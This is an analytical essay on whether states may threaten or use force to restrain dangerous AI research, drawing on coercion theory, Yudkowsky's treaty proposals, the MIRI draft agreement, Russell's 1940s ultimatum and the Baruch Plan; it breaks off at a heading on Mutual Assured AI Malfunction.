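# Coercive bargaining over hazardous research: when a party may escalate to force a compromise

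## The dispute, the kinds of pressure and an example with numbers

Coercive bargaining over hazardous research is the use of threats, and sometimes force, to make a state, company or group stop or restrain research that others believe could kill very many people. Governments have used sanctions, sabotage and air strikes against nuclear programmes for decades. The current dispute concerns artificial intelligence (AI), especially superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The *Objector* is the party that regards the research as catastrophically dangerous and wants it stopped or restrained. The *Developer* is the party that conducts the research or wants to. The question is whether the Objector may threaten or attack the Developer to get a compromise, and what compromise it could fairly ask for.

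### The dispute in December 2026

The United States and China lead the development of AI, and the American government treats it as a race. Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC "We must stay ahead" after President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November.

Many researchers think the end point of this race endangers everyone. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI capabilities could outrun human oversight and control, though it said it was "highly uncertain". Burnham read the warning to a parliamentary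 committee on 30 November, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

Developers voice the same fear. OpenAI wrote that day that it would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control by building it, and proposed industry-wide limits that would rise as safeguards improved, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Its rival Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks. It also said it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, which Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes as an experiment. So a Developer may take the danger seriously and still go on, because it judges the risk manageable or expects a less careful rival to take its place.

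No treaty limits how capable an AI system may become. The United States and China agreed in September to keep talking and to set up a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents, but the experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected little beyond that. In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI in general). Trump has rejected "any form of globalist regulation", but he also said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

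Other governments want more. In September, 22 political leaders signed a declaration asking for mandatory testing and for the United Nations to consider a body that could verify compliance. Neither the United States nor China signed, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*. Burnham hopes that the G20 will adopt a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists its four principles: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment and public benefit. For now the compact is a non-binding British proposal that aims for agreement on acceptable risks, not a halt to development, according to Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي*. US Senator Bernie Sanders wants an outright ban and intends to revive his bill for one in January,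 according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders pushes plan to ward off AI ‘catastrophe for humanity’*.

### What sets hazardous research apart

Much lawful work is dangerous, but when a chemical plant leaks, the victims usually live under the same law as the owner, and a court can make the owner pay. That arrangement doesn't cover the hazardous research discussed here. The harm crosses borders, so many of the people at risk have no vote where the research is done. It may also be irreversible, and damages can't compensate people who have died. The people at risk never consented to it, and most of the gains go to others.

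Superintelligence would be an extreme case. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) separates three dangers in a race between the United States and China: a rival may win, the race may trigger a war, and humanity may lose control of the AI. Past arms races carried the first two dangers. Loss of control is new, and it would ruin the winner along with everyone else, though according to the paper none of its scenarios is inevitable.

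An Objector's case depends on the danger it fears. A state that fears only its rival's victory is defending its own rank, while one that fears loss of control can claim to protect the Developer's citizens as well as its own. In practice the motives mix, and a Developer has some reason to suspect the selfish one. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports, from interviews with participants, that when American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side dismissed the danger of runaway AI as academic and turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, the US national security advisor at the time of the meeting, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal for limits as "a trap".

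### Threat or defence: the baseline problem

*Coercion* means getting someone to act by threatening to make them worse off than a stated baseline if they refuse, and the hard part is choosing that baseline.

Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969) separates threats from offers by comparing a proposal with the normal or expected course of events. A proposal is a threat if it makes refusing worse than that course, and an offer if it makes complying better. But "expected" can mean what will probably happen or what morally ought to happen. Nozick imagines an owner who beats his slave every morning and one day promises to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what the slave can predict, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to treat him. Nozick tentatively suggested that when the two courses differ, the right baseline is the one the recipient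 prefers, which makes the owner's proposal a threat.

Under that rule, "stop or we strike" always counts as a threat, because the Developer prefers to continue its research undisturbed whether or not it has any right to. This may be fine as a classification, but it doesn't settle whether the threat is wrong.

Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) defines coercion partly in moral terms. On his account, a proposal coerces someone when it would leave them worse off than they have a right to be and they have no reasonable alternative to giving in. A prosecutor who says "plead guilty to this or stand trial for that" does not coerce a defendant whom she could rightfully have tried anyway. By the same reasoning, "stop or we strike" is coercive if the Developer had a right to do the research, but may be a warning of self-defence if it had no such right.

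The Objector's threats may be wrongful even if the Developer has no right to impose the risk. An owner may not shoot a trespasser, for example, although the trespasser has no right to be on the lawn. The Objector has to show both that the Developer was wrong to impose the risk and that carrying out the threat would be permissible. Defining coercion as wrongful pressure would therefore assume an answer to the main question. The neutral definition, with the baseline stated each time, avoids that.

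Export controls raise the same difficulty in a milder form. Refusing to sell American chips to Chinese firms withholds a benefit if those firms have no claim to the chips, but it is a penalty if the baseline is the trade that both countries had come to expect.

### Kinds of threat and kinds of force

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished *deterrence*, a threat meant to stop someone from starting something, from *compellence*, a threat meant to make someone stop or undo what they are already doing. He thought compellence was harder, partly because a state can deter by saying what would trigger its response and then waiting, but to compel it has to set a deadline and often has to start hurting the other side at once, promising to stop when it complies. The target must also back down visibly, and it needs some assurance that further demands will not follow.

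A threat over AI research can be either deterrence or compellence. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so a threat meant to prevent that last step would be deterrence. Companies are already training the models that might lead to one, so a threat meant to halt that work would be compellence. The best-known proposal in this field is *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang put forward in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Under MAIM, rival states would deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it.

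Force can also be classified by timing. *Pre-emptive force* answers an attack that is about to happen. *Preventive force* answers a more distant or merely possible danger; Israel's bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981 is a standard example. Force against AI research would almost always be preventive, because people training a model are not about to attack anyone and any catastrophe would be an unwanted by-product. The closest thing to an imminent danger would be clear evidence of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. Rendall and colleagues think a state would be especially likely to risk war if it saw a rival's systems at that stage.

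### The steps of escalation

*Escalation* is a move to a more harmful or riskier form of pressure. The forms, from mildest to most severe, are persuasion, public pressure, sanctions and export controls, covert disruption, and armed attack.

Persuasion is not coercion, because it involves no threat. Diplomatic talks and the AI Security Institute's warning are both examples of persuasion. Public pressure can make a company lose customers and a politician lose votes. Representative Yassamin Ansari applied it in November when she urged Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

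Governments begin to impose costs directly when they use sanctions and export controls. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, argued in the magazine Persuasion in June 2026 for an international ban on superintelligence, under which member countries would use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation to deter anyone outside it. He thinks this could work because the supply chain is narrow. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. The United States already uses such controls, but Bessent says their purpose is to keep the American lead. On 16 November it tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese entities rent in data centres abroad, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* in The Straits Times.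 The controls may slow a Chinese Developer, but the US government is also racing.

Covert disruption is secret sabotage, such as a cyberattack, and armed attack is open force, such as a strike on data centres. American analysts discuss intervention openly. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that American policymakers use a scenario exercise to rehearse when and how they might intervene to keep China from building artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across a wide variety of tasks). Rendall and colleagues doubt that matters would go so far. They say it is unclear whether cyberattacks would work, and they find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. Still, they think that either might risk nuclear war to deny its rival a decisive advantage, as the United States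 did in the Cuban missile crisis.

The order is only rough. A long embargo can do more harm than a brief act of sabotage, and a secret attack that the victim misreads may lead to war sooner than an open ultimatum.

### An example with numbers

Suppose a catastrophe would be a loss of 1,000 for each side, in arbitrary units. The Objector estimates a 5% chance of catastrophe if research goes ahead at full speed, and the Developer estimates 0.5%. Full-speed research that goes well brings the Developer 20 and the Objector 4. The alternative, research under inspection, is slower and brings the Developer 12 and the Objector 4, but it reduces each side's estimate of the risk to a tenth. Each side uses its own estimate to calculate the expected value of an outcome, which is the sum of its possible results, each weighted by its probability.

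| Outcome | Chance of catastrophe (Objector's estimate; Developer's) | Gain if all goes well (Objector; Developer) | Expected value for the Objector | Expected value for the Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | none | 0; 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full-speed research | 5%; 0.5% | 4; 20 | −46.2 | +14.9 |
| Inspected research | 0.5%; 0.05% | 4; 12 | −1.0 | +11.5 |
| Fighting | values by assumption | values by assumption | −30 | −40 |

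For full-speed research, the Objector estimates a 95% chance of gaining 4 and a 5% chance of losing 1,000, so its expected value is 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 3.8 − 50 = −46.2. The Developer's expected value is 0.995 × 20 − 0.005 × 1,000 = 19.9 − 5 = +14.9.

These figures are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the cost of fighting, which nobody could know beforehand, and on the tenfold cut in risk. A real Objector might not believe that inspection reduces risk that much, since the AI Security Institute itself says there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. The 5%, however, is lower than Hinton's estimate.

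With these numbers, the Objector prefers fighting (−30) to full-speed research (−46.2), so in its own view it has a reason to carry out a threat. Both sides prefer inspected research to fighting, the Objector by 29 and the Developer by 51.5. But the Developer likes full-speed research best, so it will accept inspection only if evidence, a payment or a threat changes its mind.

Different beliefs explain most, but not all, of the gap. If the Developer accepted the 5% estimate, full speed would be worth −31 to it and it would no longer want to continue at that pace. Full speed would still be worth −1.0 to the Objector even if it accepted the 0.5% estimate, because it bears the whole loss in a catastrophe and gets only a small part of the gain.

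Three terms from bargaining theory apply here. The *disagreement point* is what each party gets if there is no agreement, and gains from a deal are measured from it. That point is full-speed research if the Objector would stand aside, and fighting if it would attack. The *bargaining range* is the set of agreements that both parties prefer to fighting, which includes inspected research. A *threat advantage* is the better terms a party gets only because it can hurt the other more than it is hurt. The Developer's payoff is 40 lower from fighting than from a halt, and the Objector's is 30 lower, so the Objector might hope for such an advantage, whether or not a fair division of the gains would give it one.

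Which party concedes in this example again depends on the baseline. If the Developer had a right to full-speed research, inspection is a concession to the Objector that leaves the Developer 3.4 worse off. If the Objector had a right to a halt, the Objector concedes by giving up 1.0 so that the Developer can gain 11.5.

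## The view that force may only enforce an agreement already made

One way to settle the baseline is to write it down before anyone makes a threat. On this view, states should first agree to ban developing superintelligence and announce what will happen to anyone who breaks the ban. They may then use force only against someone who breaks it. The best-known advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that campaigns for such a ban. He expects superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone. Although an Objector can hardly fear anything worse, the view still rules out most of the force that such a fear might seem to allow.

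### The TIME article and the dispute over its wording

In March 2023 an open letter called on AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. TIME ran his answer on 29 March. In that article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he proposed an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs (the long computations that produce new AI models), with no exception for governments or armies. Governments would track every graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip used for these runs, and cap the computing power that anyone could use for training. They would lower the cap as methods became more efficient.

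Yudkowsky wrote that to enforce the moratorium, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster. He said they should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium. He also wanted diplomats to say openly that preventing extinction by AI matters more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers would accept some risk of such an exchange to make large training runs less likely.

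He proposed a conventional airstrike, not a nuclear one. In notes published soon afterwards, he explained that the nuclear risk he had in mind was retaliation by the target. A country would be attacked over the cluster, not merely for refusing to sign. A state would carry out the strike, and he did not invite private people to attack anyone in the article.

Much of the coverage was blunter. Futurism quoted the airstrike sentence accurately but filed the story under the words "AI expert bomb datacenters". Vice wrote that Yudkowsky was asking readers to fear a hypothetical extinction more than the likelihood that his own prescriptions would cause a nuclear war. The summary is hostile but describes the trade-off he proposed fairly well. Yudkowsky has since accused some opponents of inventing quotations, including a call for "nuking datacenters". The nuclear version does have a source in the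 Bankless podcast, where a few weeks before the article he had imagined a treaty under which the United States and China would both use nuclear weapons against Russia if it built too large a cluster. He later withdrew the remark.

Yudkowsky says the word "rogue" shows that he meant the defence of a ban already in force. But the article applied the word to a country outside the agreement, so a state could be rogue under a rule it had never accepted.

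### Force that people can see coming

Yudkowsky (2026) set out the reasoning at length three years later in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He begins with the libertarian complaint that every tax is ultimately enforced with a gun, because a person who refuses to pay, refuses the fine and then runs from jail will eventually get shot. He accepts this but thinks most people are right to distinguish a tax collector from a bandit. In a well-run state, violence comes from a few known sources under rules that ordinary people can learn, so anyone who pays the tax can count on not being shot.

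In Yudkowsky's view, people can stay safe from lawful force by obeying the law, even when the law is unjust. A law that takes two thirds of a peasant's harvest may be terrible, but the peasant can at least avoid the soldiers by handing over the grain. Yudkowsky wants a ban on superintelligence to give every government and company the same way to stay safe.

His second premise is that the ban must cover the whole world. If a product endangers only willing customers, he would leave the decision to them and the seller. If it harms bystanders, cities and countries can try different rules. Superintelligence could kill people on the other side of the planet, so it requires a treaty. A ban that left out Iceland would protect nobody, because someone could build the dangerous system there.

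Partial success is also worth much less here than in most campaigns. Closing one coal plant leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the air, but closing 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the victims, because other companies would buy the chips and hire the staff, and everyone would die slightly later. For the same reason, Yudkowsky argues, private violence against AI companies could not prevent the disaster.

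Some readers of the essay thought this went too far. If a national ban or the closure of one leading laboratory gained several months, governments could use the time to negotiate, and local bans might build support for a global one. Yudkowsky's premise partly allows for this, since he considers local measures useless only if they never lead to a universal rule.

Opponents often say that a worldwide ban would need a worldwide tyranny. Yudkowsky responds by comparing the ban to controls on nuclear weapons. In the 1940s and 1950s, some people thought that only a world dictatorship could stop every country from acquiring these weapons, but inspections and treaties slowed their spread for decades. Most people would never notice a rule against smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips. The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect because AI chips earn their owners a great deal of money,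 and enriched uranium never had a comparable commercial market.

The third premise is that states must announce enforcement in plain words. Yudkowsky believes many wars began because one side failed to predict when the other would fight. He cites a historical view that Hitler took the polite language of Britain's 1939 warnings over Poland for weakness, and another that Saddam Hussein misread American diplomats before he invaded Kuwait in 1990.

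A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* disputed the first example, saying that Hitler did consult a supposed expert on Britain, his foreign minister Joachim von Ribbentrop. According to the commenter, Ribbentrop had convinced himself that the British were bluffing, and he had the embassy in London supply translations from newspapers that favoured appeasement. If so, plainer wording might not have helped, because Hitler understood what Britain was saying but doubted that it would fight. An announced rule makes force predictable only if the target believes that the enforcers will act.

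### The North Korean case

Yudkowsky tests the idea on a hard hypothetical case in which the United States and China have a ban in place, and North Korea, which he credits with about 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds an unmonitored data centre. He says diplomats should then tell North Korea, sincerely, that it is terrifying both powers and that they will destroy the site with conventional weapons unless it shuts the site down. If North Korea refuses, they should carry out the strike.

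North Korea might respond to a strike with a nuclear weapon. Yudkowsky doubts it would, because the regime would not survive and probably knows that. But he would strike even if he were less sure, because he does not think fear of one country's bombs should break an arrangement that protects all life on Earth.

A rough calculation shows why he accepts the risk. Suppose retaliation were certain and killed 5 million people, while extinction would kill 8 billion. Counting lives alone, the strike would break even if the data centre had a 1 in 1,600 chance of causing extinction. If the war spread to the great powers and killed 2 billion, the break-even chance would be 1 in 4. Yudkowsky thinks a finished superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, but the calculation depends on the chance that this particular data centre would produce one, which could be far lower. He can reply that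 the whole ban is at stake, because other governments will copy a violator who gets away with it. The case for striking then depends on a forecast about those governments as well as a judgement about AI.

### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025 MIRI published the text of a treaty that would put these ideas into practice, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could admit others, and a technical body would run the inspections. The halt would last until researchers could show that superintelligence was safe to build, possibly for decades.

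The main limit is on the computation used in a training run, measured in FLOP. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. The draft prohibits runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. The upper limit is low compared with existing systems. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using existing models.

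Inspectors cannot count arithmetic operations from a distance, so they would monitor the chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. By a rough estimate, they would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP at half their peak 8-bit speed, so the owner of an undeclared cluster below the limit could break the ban only very slowly.

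The draft also restricts research, though Scher and colleagues say this is normally a bad idea. They include the restrictions because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years and would escape monitoring altogether. The restrictions cover methods that make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, and the design of better AI chips. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

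### What Article XII permits

Article XII, "Protective Actions", allows any member state to use force against a state or anyone else, including non-signatories, when there is credible evidence that the target is carrying out, or imminently intends to carry out, activities aimed at developing or deploying superintelligence in breach of the draft's core rules. The measures must be necessary and proportionate, and may include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military attacks on AI hardware.

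Under the draft, members should use force only after trying steps such as trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the United Nations Security Council. The draft waives this requirement in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". Members could end up using the waiver routinely, since Scher and colleagues themselves stress that AI may advance too fast for ordinary diplomacy.

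A state that acts must publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use the action to seize territory or overthrow a government. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the activity has ceased, once the target has verifiably given up or destroyed the chips, or once the acting state decides the threat is over. Other members promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council reviews every action and may penalise one that was unnecessary or disproportionate, but the draft doesn't require the Council's permission beforehand. Scher and colleagues hope their dispute procedure, which gives an accused member five days to explain itself, is quick enough that states will wait for a ruling, but they concede that no agreement can make states wait.

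In their notes, they give two reasons for putting all this in writing, which similar treaties usually leave implicit. The threat is central to how the agreement works, so potential violators should know about it, and written rules make abuse easier to identify. This reasoning applies Yudkowsky's argument about clear warnings to a treaty.

The legal basis is weaker than the draft's wording suggests. Article XII cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and uses the term "pre-emptive actions". But Article 51 recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", and building a data centre isn't an armed attack. Article XII requires the forbidden activity to be imminent, but the catastrophe may be years away or may never come, so this is preventive force in the terms used earlier.

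The precedents have a similar gap, because none shows a state accepting in advance a rule that lets an agreement's other members bomb it. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the 1998 bombing of Iraq after it obstructed weapons inspectors. These cases show that states attack programmes they fear. Iran had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but that treaty doesn't authorise its members to attack a violator, and Israel has never joined it.

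### States that never signed

Suppose a poor country outside the agreement trains a model above the limit, hoping to find treatments for a disease that kills many of its people. It has broken no promise. If the coalition bombs its data centre, the country suffers for disobeying a rule that others wrote.

Yudkowsky conceded part of this in 2023. He wrote that most treaties bind only their members, and that it is extraordinary for an alliance to declare itself ready to strike an outsider. But he thought a ban that needed every country's consent would be impossible, because one refusal would block it. He cited Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor as a precedent, though Israel acted alone and no treaty authorized the attack.

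His better reply is that the outsider is also imposing something on people who never agreed to it. A driver who rejects the speed limit still endangers pedestrians, and the police may stop him without his consent. If the danger is as great as Yudkowsky believes, a government can't gain a right to threaten every other population by refusing to sign an agreement. The comparison is limited, however, because the driver can usually vote for the legislature that set the speed limit and challenge his fine in court, while the poor country has no comparable standing before the Executive Council.

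The draft goes further with states that want to leave. A member may withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it must first surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and it can still be subject to Protective Actions afterwards. Scher and colleagues had in mind North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Their clause would prevent a member from leaving to do what the treaty forbids. Because the draft allows the same force against states that consented, states that refused and states that withdrew, the justification for force has to be the danger rather than consent.

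The agreement still gives notice, sets a measurable limit and specifies when an attack must end. It also binds the enforcers, which may be its greatest moral advantage. The United States and China would have to stop their own large training runs before they struck anyone else's, so neither could use the ban to finish the race alone, as a state might try to do by bombing a rival's data centre while expanding its own.

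### Two powers as lawmaker, judge and enforcer

The coalition may be too narrow to count as a source of law. Amendments to the draft take effect when the Executive Council unanimously agrees. Other members may send recommendations, but the Council can ignore them, so at the start Washington and Beijing could change every member's obligations on their own. The Council also reviews the use of force and decides whether a member has broken the rules. A surprise inspection needs the Council's consensus, which apparently lets either founder block an inspection of its own sites.

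Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement as realistic because the two countries lead in AI, no ban can work without them, and a small council can react faster than a large one. Each country would run its own verification and receive everything the technical body learned, so neither would have to trust the other's word. Article XII also formally protects everyone equally, because any member may act against any violator, but few members could risk striking an American or Chinese data centre.

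Yudkowsky asks that force be predictable and avoidable, and an unfair rule can meet both conditions. But some states make rules that fail this test because nobody can obey them. A Russian reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* commented that his country's laws on fraud and extremism are so broad that everyone breaks them, which lets officials punish whomever they like and call it legal.

The numerical limits in the MIRI draft pass the test, because a government can count its chips and the operations in a training run and so know whether it is over the limit. The research rules are less certain, because the technical body may redefine restricted research as the field changes. The phrase "activities aimed at" superintelligence is vaguer still, and until the Council has ruled, each member may apply it based on its own reading of the evidence. A version that allowed force only for breaches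 of the numerical limits, and only after a finding by someone other than the attacker, would be closer to Yudkowsky's idea of law. It would also be slower, and it would miss a small group that reached superintelligence through a new method on ordinary hardware.

### The charge of nuclear brinkmanship

Critics of the TIME article asked readers to imagine China telling the United States to dismantle OpenAI within six months or have its data centres bombed. They expected the United States to refuse, because giving in once would invite another demand, and then to speed up its research and hide its facilities. The threat would have raised the risk of nuclear war without lowering the risk from AI.

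Defenders answered that a treaty differs from a unilateral ultimatum because it makes the same demand of everyone, including the parties that wrote it, who have already accepted it. The force has a stated end, so a target has less reason to expect that complying will lead to further demands. Airstrikes would come only after diplomacy and sanctions had failed, and Yudkowsky insists on keeping the taboo against the first use of nuclear weapons.

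These answers are good if nearly every major power has joined the treaty, but less convincing if Russia, say, stays out. Russia's leaders would still see an American and Chinese demand to close a Russian data centre as an ultimatum from two rivals, even if the treaty backed it. The coalition could limit its strike to conventional weapons, but it could not control how Russia responded.

The critics also pointed out that an airstrike clause makes a difference to a ban only when a nuclear-armed state has held out against every other form of pressure. Yudkowsky can agree and reply that this is when the clause is needed. The coalition would then have to risk nuclear war or let the ban fail, and he has said it should risk war. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could support the rest of the treaty but leave that clause out.

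### How the first agreement comes about

All of this presupposes an agreement, and none exists. Scher and colleagues say the political will is lacking. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding obligations in stages, and they expect leaders who understand the danger to want the rest. Once the United States and China had joined, the coalition could draw in other countries by offering them access to chips and, if necessary, by imposing economic sanctions. The draft allows some coercion to bring more countries into the agreement, but reserves military force for stopping forbidden work.

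It has no comparable way to bring in the two founders. In the earlier numerical example, the Objector would rather fight than let full-speed research go on. If the Objector is China and the Developer is the United States, or the reverse, then under this view the Objector should keep trying to persuade the Developer. If persuasion fails, the Objector gets the outcome it fears most. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would let the Objector threaten sabotage without waiting for a treaty.

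The view also doesn't specify how many states must agree before their demand becomes a law. In 2023 Yudkowsky imagined Britain, the United States and China acting together against Russia if it refused to join. The draft starts with two members. If two are enough because the danger is real, it is unclear why one frightened state would have to wait for a second.

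## The view that threats may be used to bring an agreement about

The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought that a frightened side should not wait for the other to agree. Between 1945 and 1948, while only the United States had atomic bombs, he argued that the West should offer the Soviet Union a place in a system of international control and threaten it with war if it refused. Unlike Yudkowsky, who reserves force for states that break an existing ban, Russell wanted to use the threat of force to create one. Several writers on AI have since made related arguments, mostly with sabotage instead of war.

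### Russell's ultimatum

Russell expected the Soviet Union to have its own atomic bombs within a few years, and he thought a war between two powers that both had them could end civilisation. He believed that only an international authority with a monopoly on serious weapons could prevent such a war, and that Stalin would not submit to such an authority without pressure. At the time, only the West could fight an atomic war, so Russell thought humanity would survive if a Western threat led to war. He thought the war would be more destructive with each year the West delayed.

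He made this case in print as early as October 1945, in the magazine *Cavalcade*. He proposed a confederation, led by the United States, to control atomic weapons. If the Soviet Union refused to join after time to consider, he thought war would be justified, and added that a pretext would not be hard to find. In December 1947 he told the Royal Empire Society in London that the West should build an alliance strong enough to tell Russia to join on the alliance's terms or face war. He was inclined to think Russia would give in.

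In private he was less hopeful. In May 1948 he wrote to an American correspondent, Walter Marseille, that he did not expect the Russians to yield without a war, and that they would probably overrun Western Europe before they lost. He thought the war would be worth fighting anyway. The people of Western Europe, who had not been consulted, would have suffered much of the harm.

Russell's later accounts of this conflict. In 1953 he said that Communists had invented the story that he had supported a preventive war. When John Freeman put the same charge to him on BBC television in 1959, he replied that it was "entirely true" and that he did not repent of it. He said he had wanted to put great pressure on Moscow to accept the American plan for atomic energy, and had thought war might be necessary if Moscow kept refusing. He also accepted that nobody should make such a threat without being ready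 to have the bluff called. Later that year he told readers of *The Listener* that he had forgotten his statements of the 1940s until other people showed them to him.

By 1959 he was campaigning for nuclear disarmament. He saw no inconsistency, because both sides now had hydrogen bombs and the threat would have been suicidal. His earlier argument does depend on a temporary advantage, but that dependence also made the argument hard for Moscow to trust. A state that threatens war while it is ahead might be doing so for its own benefit, even if it claims to be protecting civilisation.

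### The Baruch Plan

The plan that Russell wanted to impose came from Washington. In early 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, worked out a scheme for international ownership with a panel of advisers that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They doubted that inspectors could police national atomic industries, because a country could use much the same plant to make reactor fuel or bomb material. If an international authority owned all the uranium mines and dangerous plants, inspectors would have an easier job, because any government that had such a plant would already be in violation.

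President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch, who presented the proposal to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept international ownership and added swift punishment for violators. Permanent members of the Security Council can normally veto action against themselves, but he insisted that no veto should protect a state that broke the atomic agreement. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working.

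Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months, and the veto would stay. The Soviet government objected that under Baruch's timetable it would have to open its territory to inspectors while the Americans still had their bombs. It also expected Western governments to hold a majority in the new authority, which could then direct part of the Soviet economy and vote to punish the Soviet Union. The United States would still know how to build a bomb even if it gave up the ones it had. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build one, so he may not have wanted any version of the plan.

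Acheson disliked Baruch's clause on punishment because he thought it gave Moscow a reason to refuse without making anyone safer. Whatever the voting rules, if a great power broke the agreement, the others would have to decide whether to fight it. In December 1946 the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, and Soviet opposition then blocked it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

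The US government never attached Russell's ultimatum to the plan, so we can't infer from the Soviet refusal what the ultimatum would have achieved. The threat might have been hard to carry out, because the United States had only about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and the Soviet army was in the middle of Europe.

The case also differs from most disputes over hazardous research because the Objector had already finished the same research. Washington was asking Moscow to give up the chance to build a weapon that Washington would keep for the time being. A state that led in AI and demanded that others stop first would face the same objection.

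### Belfield's three responses

In 2022 Haydn Belfield, then a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, posed a similar problem for AI, called the "rival AI deployment problem." A state has convincing evidence that a rival will probably be able to deploy advanced AI within two years, and it fears what the rival will do. Belfield considers three responses: acquiescing, seeking an agreement before deployment, or threatening coercion.

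Acquiescence avoids a conflict, but it lets the rival choose the system's safety precautions and purposes. Great powers seldom accept such a disadvantage, but they sometimes do. The United States let the Soviet Union build the bomb, despite Russell's advice, and the Soviet leadership later let its own state dissolve without a major war.

Belfield suggests that under an agreement, no one should deploy a system until its developers can prove it is aligned, meaning it pursues the goals they intended. The states would also have to settle what the system is for. They could easily agree on medical research, but research in fundamental physics might lead to new weapons, and even a project to deflect asteroids could have military uses. Each side would need assurance that the other was complying. They could build the system jointly, as European countries built the particle physics laboratory CERN,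 or monitor each other's chips and experts. Belfield also imagines a lock that would stop either state from starting a large training run without the other's permission.

Coercion could mean sanctions, covert operations or military strikes. Iran's nuclear programme drew sanctions and covert sabotage, and Israel threatened to bomb it. Belfield expects such measures to delay a determined state more often than they stop it, and after each failure the coercer is tempted to try something more dangerous.

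He concludes that an agreement is the least bad option, though he isn't sure that states could make their promises credible. He accepts that some threats may be justified, because very careful ones might bring a rival back to negotiations. One reader answered that the threat of invasion would be the main reason for a leading state to accept limits. This objection is a real difficulty for anyone who hopes to rely on talks, but it leaves out the leading state's own fear of losing control of its system and whatever other countries might offer in exchange for limits.

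### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

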